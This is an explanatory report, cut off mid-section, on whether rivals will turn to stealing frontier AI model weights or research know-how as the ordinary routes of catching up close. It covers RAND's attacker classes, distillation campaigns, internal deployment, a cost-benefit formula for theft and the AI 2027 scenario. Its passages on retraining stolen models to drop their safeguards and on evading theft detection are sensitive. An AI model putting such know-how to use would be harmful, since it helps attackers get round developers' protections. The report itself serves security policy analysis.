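# Espionage and AI model theft when rivals lose other ways to catch up

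## How rivals catch up, and what there is to steal

AI model theft is copying an AI model, or the knowledge behind it, out of the organisation that built it without permission. Security specialists call this exfiltration. The main targets are the frontier labs, a small group of companies whose models match or exceed the best available at the time. Companies and governments that trail these labs have mostly caught up by reading the leaders' papers, hiring their staff, studying their products and training their own models on those products' answers. These ordinary routes need no break-in or planted spy. Some researchers argue that theft becomes more attractive as these routes yield less, especially when the leader has an AI system that does AI research itself.

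### What a frontier lab makes

A lab's best-known product is its AI model, which is stored as a file of numbers called weights. A modern model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines the weights as the strengths of the connections between those units. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights as the model makes mistakes. The first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

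A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to RAND, a thief with the weights needs only the model's architecture, which is the layout of the network before training, and chips to run it. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights. RAND estimated at the time that running the model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. Running thousands of copies requires proportionally more chips.

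Besides the weights, a lab has a great deal of code that filters the training data, runs the training and serves the finished model to users. Some of this code embodies what *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls algorithmic insights: techniques, methods and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. An insight may improve the main training run (a new network design, a better way to clean data), improve later refinement (rewarding a model for answers that people prefer) or lower the cost of running the finished model. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. At that rate, a lab whose methods are a year ahead needs about a third as many chips as a follower to get the same performance.

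Insights vary in size far more than weights do. Some fill tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit in a few sentences that an employee could repeat at a party. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) compares a stolen set of weights, at 2 terabytes, with a useful share of a month's secrets, at 1 kilobyte of text. Dean calls this a difference of about a million times, but those figures give a ratio of about two billion.

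Labs also hold records of their experiments, including the failures. Unlike a technique that worked, one that the lab tried and dropped may leave no trace in the finished model, and a follower without the records can use months of chip time learning that it fails. Figures for the Chinese company DeepSeek give some idea of what experiments cost. It reported $5.6 million in computing costs for the final training run of its V3 model and noted that this excluded earlier research and trial experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million, though that hardware also served other purposes.

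### The ordinary routes

Rivals can learn ideas from published papers. The transformer, the network design beneath most leading models, reached the rest of the field through a 2017 paper, and anyone with chips and engineers could build on it. But papers seldom include the lab's working code or data, and they rarely describe the variants that did not work.

A researcher who changes employers can supply some of what a paper left out, because they know what failed and can judge what deserves another try. Dean estimated in 2025 that around 1,000 employees at the leading American lab had fairly broad access to its insights and could probably reproduce them from memory. They cannot memorise the weights, and the law generally forbids them to take the files. Their knowledge also loses value over time, with some insights giving an advantage for weeks and others for years.

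What rivals can learn from a released model depends on how it is released. If the developer publishes the weights (an "open-weight" release), rivals get the whole working model and can run it, alter it and examine its structure, but they don't get the training data or the recipe. If the developer sells access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send questions and receive answers, rivals see only the model's behaviour. Outsiders can still infer part of a model's architecture from its test results, outputs and response times, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Their example of a concept that outsiders could easily notice and reverse-engineer is reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. A subtle training trick may not be detectable from the model's behaviour.

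A rival can copy a model's behaviour through distillation, which means putting many questions to a strong "teacher" model and training a "student" model to imitate its answers. This can be very cheap. Bengio and colleagues report that DeepSeek refined a smaller model on the outputs of its own R1 model for about $10,000, not counting the student's original training. The student picks up abilities in the areas the questions covered, but the rival does not get the teacher's weights or learn how the teacher's developer produced those abilities.

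The legality of some distillation is in dispute. In 2024 RAND listed distillation with bribery and break-ins among the ways to attack a model's weights. In April 2026 the White House accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to avoid detection while they extracted capabilities from American models. Such campaigns can involve millions of queries, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Three American security agencies repeated the charge in September. They accepted that distillation is a legitimate and useful research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, but objected to how Chinese companies had used it. CyberScoop reported the accusation as one of illegal distillation. This report counts distillation as an ordinary route because it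 works by querying a model that is on sale.

### Models that stay inside the lab

Rivals can use that route only if the lab releases the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Labs do this with every new model for a time, if only to test it. Stix and colleagues, most of them at the safety organisation Apollo Research, expect labs to keep a growing number of the most capable systems internal, possibly for as long as those systems are in use.

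Stix and colleagues give two reasons a lab might keep an AI system for internal use. A system that can do the work of AI researchers replaces the lab's scarcest and most valuable labour, so the lab may earn more by using it than by selling it. A lab that improves its own research this way also pulls further ahead, giving it a reason to show competitors less. Both are arguments about incentives, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know little about what labs run internally.

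When a lab uses a model only internally, rivals can't download, query or distil it. They can still read the lab's published research, hire researchers who leave, and distil whatever weaker model the lab sells. But to copy the internal model's behaviour, they have to break in or recruit an insider.

### Automated researchers and the research multiplier

The internal system that matters most in this debate is the automated researcher, an AI system that does a large share of AI research, such as choosing, coding and running experiments. In *Takeoff Forecast*, another supplement to AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divide that work into selecting and executing experiments. They expect AI to take over execution first, because checking whether code works is easier than checking whether an experiment was worth doing.

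OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take an experienced researcher several days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. As of September 2026, OpenAI was still working towards an automated AI researcher, which it aims to have by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions.

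The research multiplier measures what such a system is worth to its owner. It is how many times faster AI research goes with the system's help than without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland ask how many weeks of work without AI equal one week with it. If the answer is five, the multiplier is 5.

Suppose two labs start level, but one has an AI system that makes its research five times faster. After ten weeks, that lab has made 50 weeks of progress at the unaided pace, and the other has made ten. The second lab would need 40 weeks to close the gap unaided, but only eight weeks at the first lab's pace. A gap stated in months therefore means little unless the report also states the pace.

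The multiplier is easy to confuse with measures of how much work AI agents do. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday of human labour, but cautioned that the overall pace of progress would probably not keep up with such metrics. Researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish and decide what the results mean. For this reason, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a system that made coding about 100 times faster would speed up research as a whole only about five times.

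Definitions of acceleration also differ. For a forecasting exercise, METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described it as a year's worth of 2018–2024 progress every four months, or three times the earlier pace. METR's measure includes gains from additional computing power, while Kokotajlo and Lifland count only better algorithms and rule out any large increase in computing power. A threefold speedup therefore means different things on the two measures.

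### Who might steal, and with what means

A rival company wants a better product or a faster research programme, and it usually has the chips and engineers to use what it steals. But if the theft is exposed, the company can face lawsuits, criminal charges against its staff and the loss of foreign customers and suppliers.

States have wider aims, including military advantage and the health of their own AI industry, and may hand what they steal to a domestic company. They risk sanctions and diplomatic retaliation, but they can keep their officers out of reach of foreign courts. Members of a criminal group face prison if caught, and the group would often be unable to train a large model. It can still profit because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, a thief without the resources to exploit an insight might sell it to someone who has them. An employee can work for any of these actors,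 or act alone out of a grudge.

Types of attacker overlap, since a company may have its government's help and a state may hire criminals. RAND therefore sorted attackers by the resources behind a single operation instead of by who they are. Its five classes of operational capacity (OC) run from amateurs to the most capable states, and each has a matching security level (SL), the protection that should stop it.

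| Attacker class | Typical members | People and time | Budget for one operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks | 1 person, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | 1 person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | 10 people, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
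| OC4 | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

Insiders don't fit neatly on the scale because they have far less money than a criminal syndicate but already have access to the building. RAND grouped the two because defending against either takes a comparable investment. For a lab worried about governments, the step from OC4 to OC5 matters most. Each leading cyber power can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations it cares about most.

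The levels are based on expert judgement from interviews with 32 specialists in security and AI. They agreed much more closely about what the weaker attackers (OC1 to OC3) can do than about what the two strongest classes can do. RAND also defines the higher levels more cautiously. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of its attackers.

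Despite those limits, the 2024 framework is still the common standard. Dean used it for the AI 2027 forecasts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced both scales in 2026 and added a parallel set of levels for insights. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for facilities that would meet SL5.

### Where opinions divide

People who accept these definitions still disagree about whether the ordinary routes are closing. A lab can publish less and keep its best model internal while its researchers still change jobs and rivals still learn from its products. A follower that loses a route won't necessarily turn to theft. It might spend more on its own research or accept being further behind.

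There is also disagreement about whether model weights or research insights are more valuable to steal. Stolen weights work immediately but lose value as newer models appear. Insights are useless without chips and talent, but they can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Automated researchers complicate the comparison because their weights can be used to produce new insights. How much a lab should worry about any of this depends on how well it can protect what it has, against which class of attacker, and how much it is willing to slow its research to do so.

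## The case that theft pays more as other routes close

According to this argument, a lead in automated research helps a lab extend that lead. A lab in this position gains more from using its best AI system than from selling it, so it keeps the system in-house. Rivals then learn less by ordinary means, which leaves them with theft, and what they would steal is worth more than before. The argument treats theft as a substitute for the ordinary routes, in the economic sense that people buy more of one good when the price of another rises.

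Stix and colleagues argue for the first two premises but exclude theft by outsiders from their scope. The further argument about theft comes mostly from people connected with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary by Oscar Delaney and Ashwin Acharya in AI Frontiers, gives the fullest version. Delaney and Acharya also call internal systems a prime target for theft in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*. Delaney and Christopher Covino wrote an opinion article, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, which The Cipher Brief published in 2025. These works share an author, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

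### A lead that feeds itself

The phrase "winner takes all" comes from economics. Training a model is expensive, but each answer then costs a few cents, so the first company with a good model can serve a large market and leave little for latecomers. The 2025 International AI Safety Report used the phrase in that sense. Stix and colleagues extend it to research. A company that could expand from hundreds of AI researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions would speed up its own progress, and the company furthest ahead has the best AI system to do that research.

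A constant research multiplier above 1 widens a lead at a steady rate. If the leader works at three times the unaided pace and its rival has no such help, the gap grows by two weeks of unaided progress every week. The lead compounds only if the extra research also raises the multiplier. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop, a fictional American lab's multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and 50 in September.

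This rise can stop. Researchers find the easier improvements first, and faster thinking does not produce the chips that experiments need. One example in the scenario is a lab that works 100 times faster than unaided researchers. If those researchers would have hit diminishing returns after five to ten years, the lab hits them in about 18 to 37 days. Its rivals then have time to catch up by ordinary means. So the first premise is strongest, and rivals would have the most reason to steal, while the multiplier is still rising.

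### Why the leader would keep its best system

Stix and colleagues base their argument on the two incentives described earlier, the value of automated research labour and the wish to protect a lead. They think labs could go from competing to release models quickly to limiting rivals' access to their most advanced systems and saying as little as possible about them.

Many AI researchers also expect labs to hold back their best systems. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, most from frontier labs and universities. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer on whether labs would release models that can speed up AI research, half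 expected labs to keep them internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or the government.

The most common reason for not releasing a model, given in 12 of the interviews, was that a release would help competitors. Ten interviewees cited the shortage of computing power, since chips that are serving customers cannot also run experiments. One former frontier-lab scientist suggested that $100,000 of computing might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. Six mentioned the spread of capabilities, including through distillation. If that fear is common among lab executives, the leading lab has a reason to close an ordinary route when rivals succeed in using it to catch up.

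Labs also have a financial reason to release their models. In ten interviews, researchers pointed out that labs depend on investors and revenue. A startup founder said that a lab has to raise another $20 billion every year, which is hard to do without growing sales. A doctoral student expected labs to compromise by training a large model, keeping it, and selling cheaper models distilled from it, which would leave rivals something to learn from. These forecasts come from a small, self-selected group. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, some of whom they recruited because they had published on AI that improves itself.

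*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives another reason for secrecy. It models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI. If capabilities outrun safety, both risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits, so under some conditions they hold each other to a slower pace. The paper then adds a lag between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A longer lag makes it more tempting to abandon the slower pace, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. But the firm earns nothing from a capability until it deploys it. The model does not include theft, but it suggests that a rival would value knowing how far the leader's internal systems had advanced, even if it could not copy them.

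### What that leaves for rivals

A follower that learns from released models can get close to them, but it can't start until the lab releases them. AI Frontiers argues that because of this delay, a country that wants to be at the frontier would have to steal the internal model soon after the lab trains it, while one content to be a fast follower can wait for the release. Delaney and Acharya add that training runs were approaching $1 billion and needed chips that American export controls aim to keep from China and Russia, so stealing a finished model could be far more attractive than building one from scratch.

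Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies may become reluctant to release models that materially speed up AI research, for fear of helping competitors. They say this could widen the gap between internal and public models and make the internal ones more attractive to steal.

The article in The Cipher Brief reaches the same conclusion from a different premise. Covino and Delaney put Chinese AI seven to ten months behind American AI and expected internal models to become attractive targets as China closed that gap, whereas the follower in the substitution argument steals because it is falling behind. Both accounts can be right if a close follower has already learned most of what it can from public models, but then the follower's skill matters as much as the loss of other routes.

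The third premise also depends on what the leader sells. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) warns that Chinese developers secure gains with each new generation of American models they distil, just as AI comes close to speeding up its own development. The Chinese company MiniMax claims that its M2.7 model helped with its own training. A rival that can build a useful automated researcher by distilling products has less need to steal one. The argument therefore holds only if the leader's internal system is well ahead of anything on sale.

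### The thief's choice as a formula

The argument can be reduced to a comparison of costs and benefits:

gain from theft = p × v × m − cost − expected penalty

Here p is the chance that the theft succeeds, v is the value to the thief of one month of progress, and m is the number of months that theft recovers beyond what the ordinary routes would recover. The expected penalty is the harm from sanctions, prosecution or retaliation, multiplied by the chance of suffering it. The thief incurs the cost whether or not the attempt works, so p multiplies only the benefit.

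Suppose a rival is 12 months behind and each month of progress is worth $1 billion to it. A theft has a 30% chance of success, and its cost and expected penalty total $1 billion. If ordinary routes recover 9 of the 12 months, theft can add at most 3. The expected benefit is then at most 0.3 × 3 × $1 billion, or $0.9 billion, so the rival loses at least $0.1 billion on average by trying. If ordinary routes recover only 3 months, a theft with the same odds and cost can add up to 9. The expected benefit rises to as much as $2.7 billion, and the rival gains up to $1.7 billion on average.

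Theft breaks even in this example when it adds three and a third months, so the rival does better not to steal as long as ordinary means still recover more than about 8.7 of the 12 months. A lab could therefore close some routes without making theft worthwhile, but once recovery falls to that threshold, a small further closure makes theft the better choice.

The formula gives every month of progress the same value, but if leads compound, a month late in the race may be worth far more than an early one, which strengthens the case for theft. The formula also compares stealing only with not stealing. A rival could instead spend the same $1 billion on chips or on its own researchers, whose work becomes more valuable when the rival can no longer copy the leader's. For the argument to hold, theft has to be a better investment than those alternatives as well as better than it was before.

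### Where the argument can fail

Theft may not increase even if the ordinary routes to catching up close, for three reasons. A rival may need those routes to use what it steals, the lab may tighten security as it closes them, or the rival may already be stealing all it can. The table shows each objection applied to the same illustrative numbers.

| Situation | Theft adds | p | Cost and penalty | Gain from theft |
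|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes open | 3 months | 0.3 | $1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| Routes close | 9 months | 0.3 | $1 billion | +$1.7 billion |
| Routes close; thief can use only a third of what it takes | 3 months | 0.3 | $1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| Routes close; lab tightens security | 9 months | 0.1 | $1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| Routes open; theft is cheap | 3 months | 0.3 | $0.5 billion | +$0.4 billion |
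| Routes close; theft is cheap | 9 months | 0.3 | $0.5 billion | +$2.2 billion |

Theft and the ordinary routes may each make the other more useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find that algorithmic insights are spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and staff expertise. A rival that can no longer hire from the leader or read its papers would understand less of a stolen codebase. In *AI 2027*, Russian spies routinely take algorithmic secrets from American labs, but Russia can make little use of them because it has no notable project of its own.

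A thief also needs skilled people to make use of stolen weights. Covino and Delaney describe a "take and transfer" approach in which Chinese developers would distil a stolen model into smaller, cheaper ones, as DeepSeek had done with its own R1 model. That would get round the shortage of chips, but it takes the same expertise as distillation by ordinary means. If losing the ordinary routes left a thief able to use only a third of what it stole, the extra incentive to steal in the example would disappear.

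This objection is weak if labs only switch to internal deployment, but much stronger if they also stop publishing and keep their staff from moving to rivals. With internal deployment alone, rivals can still read a lab's papers and hire its staff, and both would teach a thief how to use a stolen model. Rivals also keep what they have already learned. The thief may steal the missing knowledge too, and Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, thinks that an attacker able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the lab's secrets as well.

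Security can also change as other routes to catching up close. Delaney and colleagues argue that withholding a model makes it more tempting to steal, but they add in a footnote that it is likely no easier to steal than a public model, and possibly harder. Labs might also deliberately protect withheld models better. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) proposes that labs guard their riskier internal models more strongly than their leading public ones, well enough to stop at least OC4 attackers. OpenAI's safety framework already includes this principle for models that reach its "Critical" level of danger, whether or not the company releases them.

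A lab has good reason to make both changes together. The Effective Altruism Forum post *increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* points out that the winner of a race does not stay ahead for long if rivals can easily steal its weights. Likewise, a lab that gives up sales to keep its best model from competitors gains little if they can steal it anyway. But strong security is expensive and can slow research, so AI Frontiers expects companies in a race to spend too little on it. In the example, the lab would have to cut the thief's chance of success from 30% to below about 11% to make theft not worth attempting.

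Economists who study espionage also account for the target's response. *Strategically Acting on Information* (2024) summarises work by Solan and Yariv on games in which one player can pay for information about the other's move. The spy gains from the information, but a target who knows of the spying changes its behaviour, and the outcome depends on both effects. Barrachina and colleagues studied spying by a company that may enter an established firm's market, and found that the established firm benefits from the spying when both sides know how accurate it is. These models deal with spying on an opponent's plans, whereas an AI thief copies something it can use, but they still give a reason not to hold p fixed while everything else changes.

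Closing other routes also doesn't increase theft if a state is already stealing all it can. When theft is easy, as in the last two rows of the table, it is worthwhile even while the ordinary routes are open, so closing them raises the reward without changing the decision. This situation is more plausible for algorithmic secrets, which an insider can pass on in conversation, than for weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, though a successful theft might never become public.

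A state that already spies as much as it can still has to choose its targets, because it can mount only a handful of OC5 operations. If other routes to the best AI close, the state could drop another target and try to steal a lab's internal model instead. Total espionage would stay the same, but more of it would be aimed at the lab.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* presents a version of the argument as a fictional scenario. OpenBrain, the leading American company, builds Agent-1, a model that makes its algorithmic research 50% faster. In mid-2026 the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind, and China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. DeepCent's weaker models also slow its algorithmic progress. Chinese intelligence already steals OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets routinely, and it now steps up its plans to steal the company's model weights.

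The agencies think they can carry out the theft, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would detect it and tighten its security. China's leaders must choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model, at the risk that OpenBrain's security improves first. The formula above does not account for this choice. A theft today can prevent a more valuable one later, so a patient thief may wait even when stealing now would be worthwhile.

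By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its research. The company says it is withholding the model because of its dangers, but its real reason is to concentrate on its own research. Chinese spies inside the company know what Agent-2 can do, and in February China steals the weights. OpenBrain detects the transfer. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team, and the president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do no serious immediate damage. In August DeepCent is using the stolen model but still moves at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips.

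The story supports the first premise better than the third. Chinese intelligence steps up its plans for the theft in mid-2026, after OpenBrain has released Agent-1 and while DeepCent could still query it. A summary of AI 2027 gives the motive: "Falling behind in software progress, China steals the model weights". OpenBrain's decision to withhold Agent-2 may make the theft more urgent, but China was already planning it before that decision. The years of earlier spying also fit the view that a state steals what it can whether or not other routes are open.

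In the scenario, China does not steal the later models, Agent-3 and Agent-4. One of its authors later said online that this had been a toss-up and that a second theft was very plausible. The author left it out mainly because OpenBrain and the American government could quickly make another theft harder and slower to prepare, and because China was only two to three months behind through 2027, too small a gap to justify the higher cost. In the worked example, too, a gain of three months does not cover the $1 billion cost, even before security improves.

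But OpenBrain makes far more progress in those months than it did in earlier ones. In the scenario, its multiplier rises from 10 in June 2027 to 25 in August, when DeepCent is two months behind. Two months of work at those speeds equals between 20 and 50 months of unaided research. In mid-2026, when the multiplier was about 1.5, a six-month gap equaled roughly nine months of unaided research. If the value of a month rises with the pace of research, a second theft would be worth more than the first, and the main arguments against it would be its cost and the time needed to prepare. A theft that takes several months to arrange might deliver a model that OpenBrain had already replaced.

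## The case that weights bring little and know-how more

The argument so far assumes that a stolen model is worth having. Banerjee considers seven possible motives for theft and concludes that the commercial ones mostly fail, because a thief would struggle to make money from the weights and would learn little from them about how to build the next model. The post is short and, by Banerjee's own account, hastily written, but its reasons deserve an answer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also argue that some research know-how is in certain respects more valuable to a rival than any single model. If both are right, a rival that can no longer learn from papers and products should spy on a lab's research rather than steal its weights.

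### Selling access to a stolen model

The most direct way to profit from a stolen model is to sell access to it, as the owner does. Banerjee thinks a state such as Russia would fail at this because it lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices. Avoiding the cost of training doesn't help the thief in a price war. The owner has already spent that money, so it can cut its price almost to the cost of running the model and still gain by keeping the customer. A thief with higher running costs would lose money if it matched that price.

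Running a model costs less per customer when there are more customers. One example is Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), an article from the makers of vLLM, open-source software for running models, K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, many of them in 896 groups called experts. It uses 16 experts for each token (about three-quarters of an English word on average). All 896 must sit in the chips' memory, although each token needs fewer than 2% of them. Serving a single customer leaves most of that memory idle at any moment, while a large provider spreads the cost of the memory over many customers.

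The developers got 370 tokens a second for a single request from 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Moonshot AI's announcement of the model, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives a price of $15 per million output tokens. At that price, one request running without a break earns about $20 an hour, or $1.25 per chip. To earn more, an operator has to fill the chips with other customers' requests, and a thief starts with no customers.

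Moonshot also saves its work on text that several requests share, such as the earlier part of a conversation. It charges $0.30 per million input tokens when it can reuse that work and $3.00 when it can't. In coding tasks, it can reuse the work more than 90% of the time. At 90%, input costs an average of $0.57 per million tokens. A thief without the same engineering would have to match that price while processing all the input from scratch.

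This argument is weaker for China than for Russia. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a paper on whether countries can build their own AI, reports that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for developing and running frontier models. A Chinese developer that already serves a model as large as K3 would have the customers and engineers to serve a stolen one. It could also distil the stolen model into its own products and sell those, as in the "take and transfer" approach described earlier.

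Banerjee makes one exception, for a stolen model that was not yet public and offers better value than anything on sale. Even then, Banerjee assumes the owner would release its best model and win the customers back, perhaps after some corporate delay. But a lab that had been withholding the model to speed up its own research would then have to use some of its chips to serve customers and let rivals study the model. The theft would therefore harm the lab even if the thief earned nothing.

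### Selling the weights themselves

A thief could instead sell the weights. Banerjee guesses that another government might pay $100 million or more, but assumes that only a country racing to build the most advanced AI would buy them. Open-weight models limit the price further, because if a buyer can download a free model that is a few months behind the leader, the stolen one is worth only those few months' lead.

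Open models therefore give rivals another way to catch up without theft. In the earlier example, theft was not worthwhile as long as a rival could close nine months of its 12-month gap by ordinary means. A rival with enough chips would be in the same position if it could use an open model three months behind the leader.

How much those months are worth depends on the task. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government evaluation that tested the hacking ability of K3 and other models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choice, while the most capable closed models did on an average of 20 flaws. The evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer might not have got those results, but a thief could, because anyone who holds the weights can retrain a model to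 drop its safeguards. Banerjee lists removing safeguards as a separate motive for theft, with mass surveillance and weapons development among the possible uses. A government that wants a model for such purposes may value it far above what it could earn by selling access.

### The chips needed to run one

A government using a model for its own purposes needs chips, even if it doesn't need customers. Woodward and Rogoyski, writing about governments that hold weights lawfully, call possession "necessary but not sufficient". They point to Moonshot's advice to run K3 on 64 or more linked chips. A thief would need similar hardware to run a stolen model of that size.

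Moonshot's advice is about efficiency, and K3 can run on much less hardware. The chipmaker AMD says the file is about 1.56 terabytes and got the model working on eight of its MI355X chips. vLLM's developers report that K3 barely fits on a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips and needs at least 16 Nvidia B200 chips. Export controls might make those chips harder to buy, but most governments could probably get 16 of them.

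An installation that small would serve few people. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national system that runs models for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Competing in frontier training costs billions. Hardware is therefore a serious obstacle for a criminal group that wants to use a stolen model widely, but much less of one for a state.

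Woodward and Rogoyski also show why a state might want a model it can run itself. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July. A foreign government can't withdraw a model this way once the weights are on a country's own servers.

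The paper recommends keeping copies of open models, and enough chips to run them, as insurance against losing access. For most governments, that is cheaper and safer than theft. The risk of losing access gives a government reason to steal only if it needs abilities that open models lack.

Running costs could also rise. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes a future in which training stays at about the scale of GPT-4 while the computing power used for each task grows a hundredfold, because models reason for longer before answering. A thief would save the relatively modest cost of training but still have to pay the high running costs. If it used the model as widely as leading models are used today, those running costs would far exceed the cost of training.

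GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* makes the more cautious claim that this trend would "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights, because access to chips would matter more. The forum post *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* suggests that small models that are expensive to run would be easier to steal but hard to exploit without a lot of money.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, whereas Forethought's scenario supposes that training has levelled off. A thief who takes a current model therefore still avoids a large training bill, even if the model is expensive to run. States are also among the few thieves that can afford to run one.

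### How quickly a stolen model ages

Forethought estimates that the saving from not training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year, as chips and algorithms improve. RAND puts the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million. Stealing a model that cost that much to train would save the thief $78 million at first. At Forethought's rate, the saving would fall to about $20 million after a year and $5 million after two.

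A model's commercial life can be even shorter. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) concluded that the four-month lifespan of GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, was too short to recoup its research and development costs, as reported in Quantum Zeitgeist's *GPT-5 Margin*. A thief would not have to recoup those costs, but would need time to copy the file, set up chips and find customers. If that took two months, half of the model's commercial life would be gone.

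As a stolen model ages, someone selling it loses more than someone using it. Customers can switch to a better model as soon as it appears, whereas a government that can't buy the better model may go on using the old one. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is still using its stolen copy of Agent-2 in August, six months after the theft. Some tasks also have a fixed standard. A model that can find flaws in software a government wants to attack can still do so after a better model is released elsewhere, although defenders may use the better one to fix the flaws first.

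A thief who takes a model before release has longer to benefit from it, because the model may still be ahead of anything on sale. This makes internal models more attractive targets. But a model's value for research can fall quickly, since its owner may be using it to build a replacement.

### The price of exposure

A public service built on a stolen model could expose the theft. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to give a distinctive response to a secret phrase. The developer could then enter the phrase into any service it suspected of running its model and look for the response. A thief who didn't know the phrase would have trouble finding it and removing the response. But distillation might remove the response, because the thief's questions would probably not include the phrase.

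If a theft is exposed, the harm to the thief may outweigh what it earns from sales. Banerjee notes that a state known to have stolen a frontier model from the United States would suffer diplomatically. Labs would also tighten security, so the thief might have only one chance. Banerjee is unsure of this and would not be surprised if attackers had many chances, because security is hard.

A state that keeps a stolen model to itself avoids part of the risk of exposure, because outsiders can't query the model. The lab may still notice the copying, and some uses, such as a cyberattack, could draw attention. Secrecy is less of a burden for a military or research user than for a business, which has to tell customers what it sells. The risk of exposure is therefore a strong reason not to serve or sell a stolen model openly, but a weaker reason not to steal one.

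### What weights reveal about methods

Banerjee's other main doubt is whether a thief would learn much from the weights. They reveal the model's architecture but not much else, so the thief won't learn from them how to build a better model.

Even the architecture may be hard to recover. In *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor imagines a thief with only a long list of named tensors, the tables of numbers that make up a model. The contributor guesses that getting the model to work could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas the design contains. For comparison, they say Google's Gemma model took a fair amount of work to get running properly, even with a paper describing it and a faulty version of the code.

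Running a model with a new design can take a lot of engineering, as Kimi K3 shows. Most of its layers keep a summary of earlier text in a fixed amount of memory, while the others keep details of every token. To handle both, vLLM's developers had to redesign how their software reuses earlier work, with help from Kimi's developer, Moonshot, which published some of its own code. A thief could probably get a slow version running without much of this work, but would need it to run the model cheaply.

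The thief may not be so badly off in practice. The same LessWrong contributor thinks that anyone able to steal the weights could very likely steal part of the code too, and that working out the architecture would then not be too hard. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also note that the weights themselves can reveal some of the innovations behind a model. A capable rival can therefore learn something from stolen weights, mostly about the finished design and much less about how the lab arrived at it.

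### Why know-how may be the better target

In their July 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider certain algorithmic insights more strategically valuable, in some respects, than any single model. A thief with a model's weights can run or adapt the model without further research. A stolen insight takes more work before it brings any benefit, but the thief can apply it to each model it trains afterwards and adapt it to its own chips. The report's term for this is a "generative advantage".

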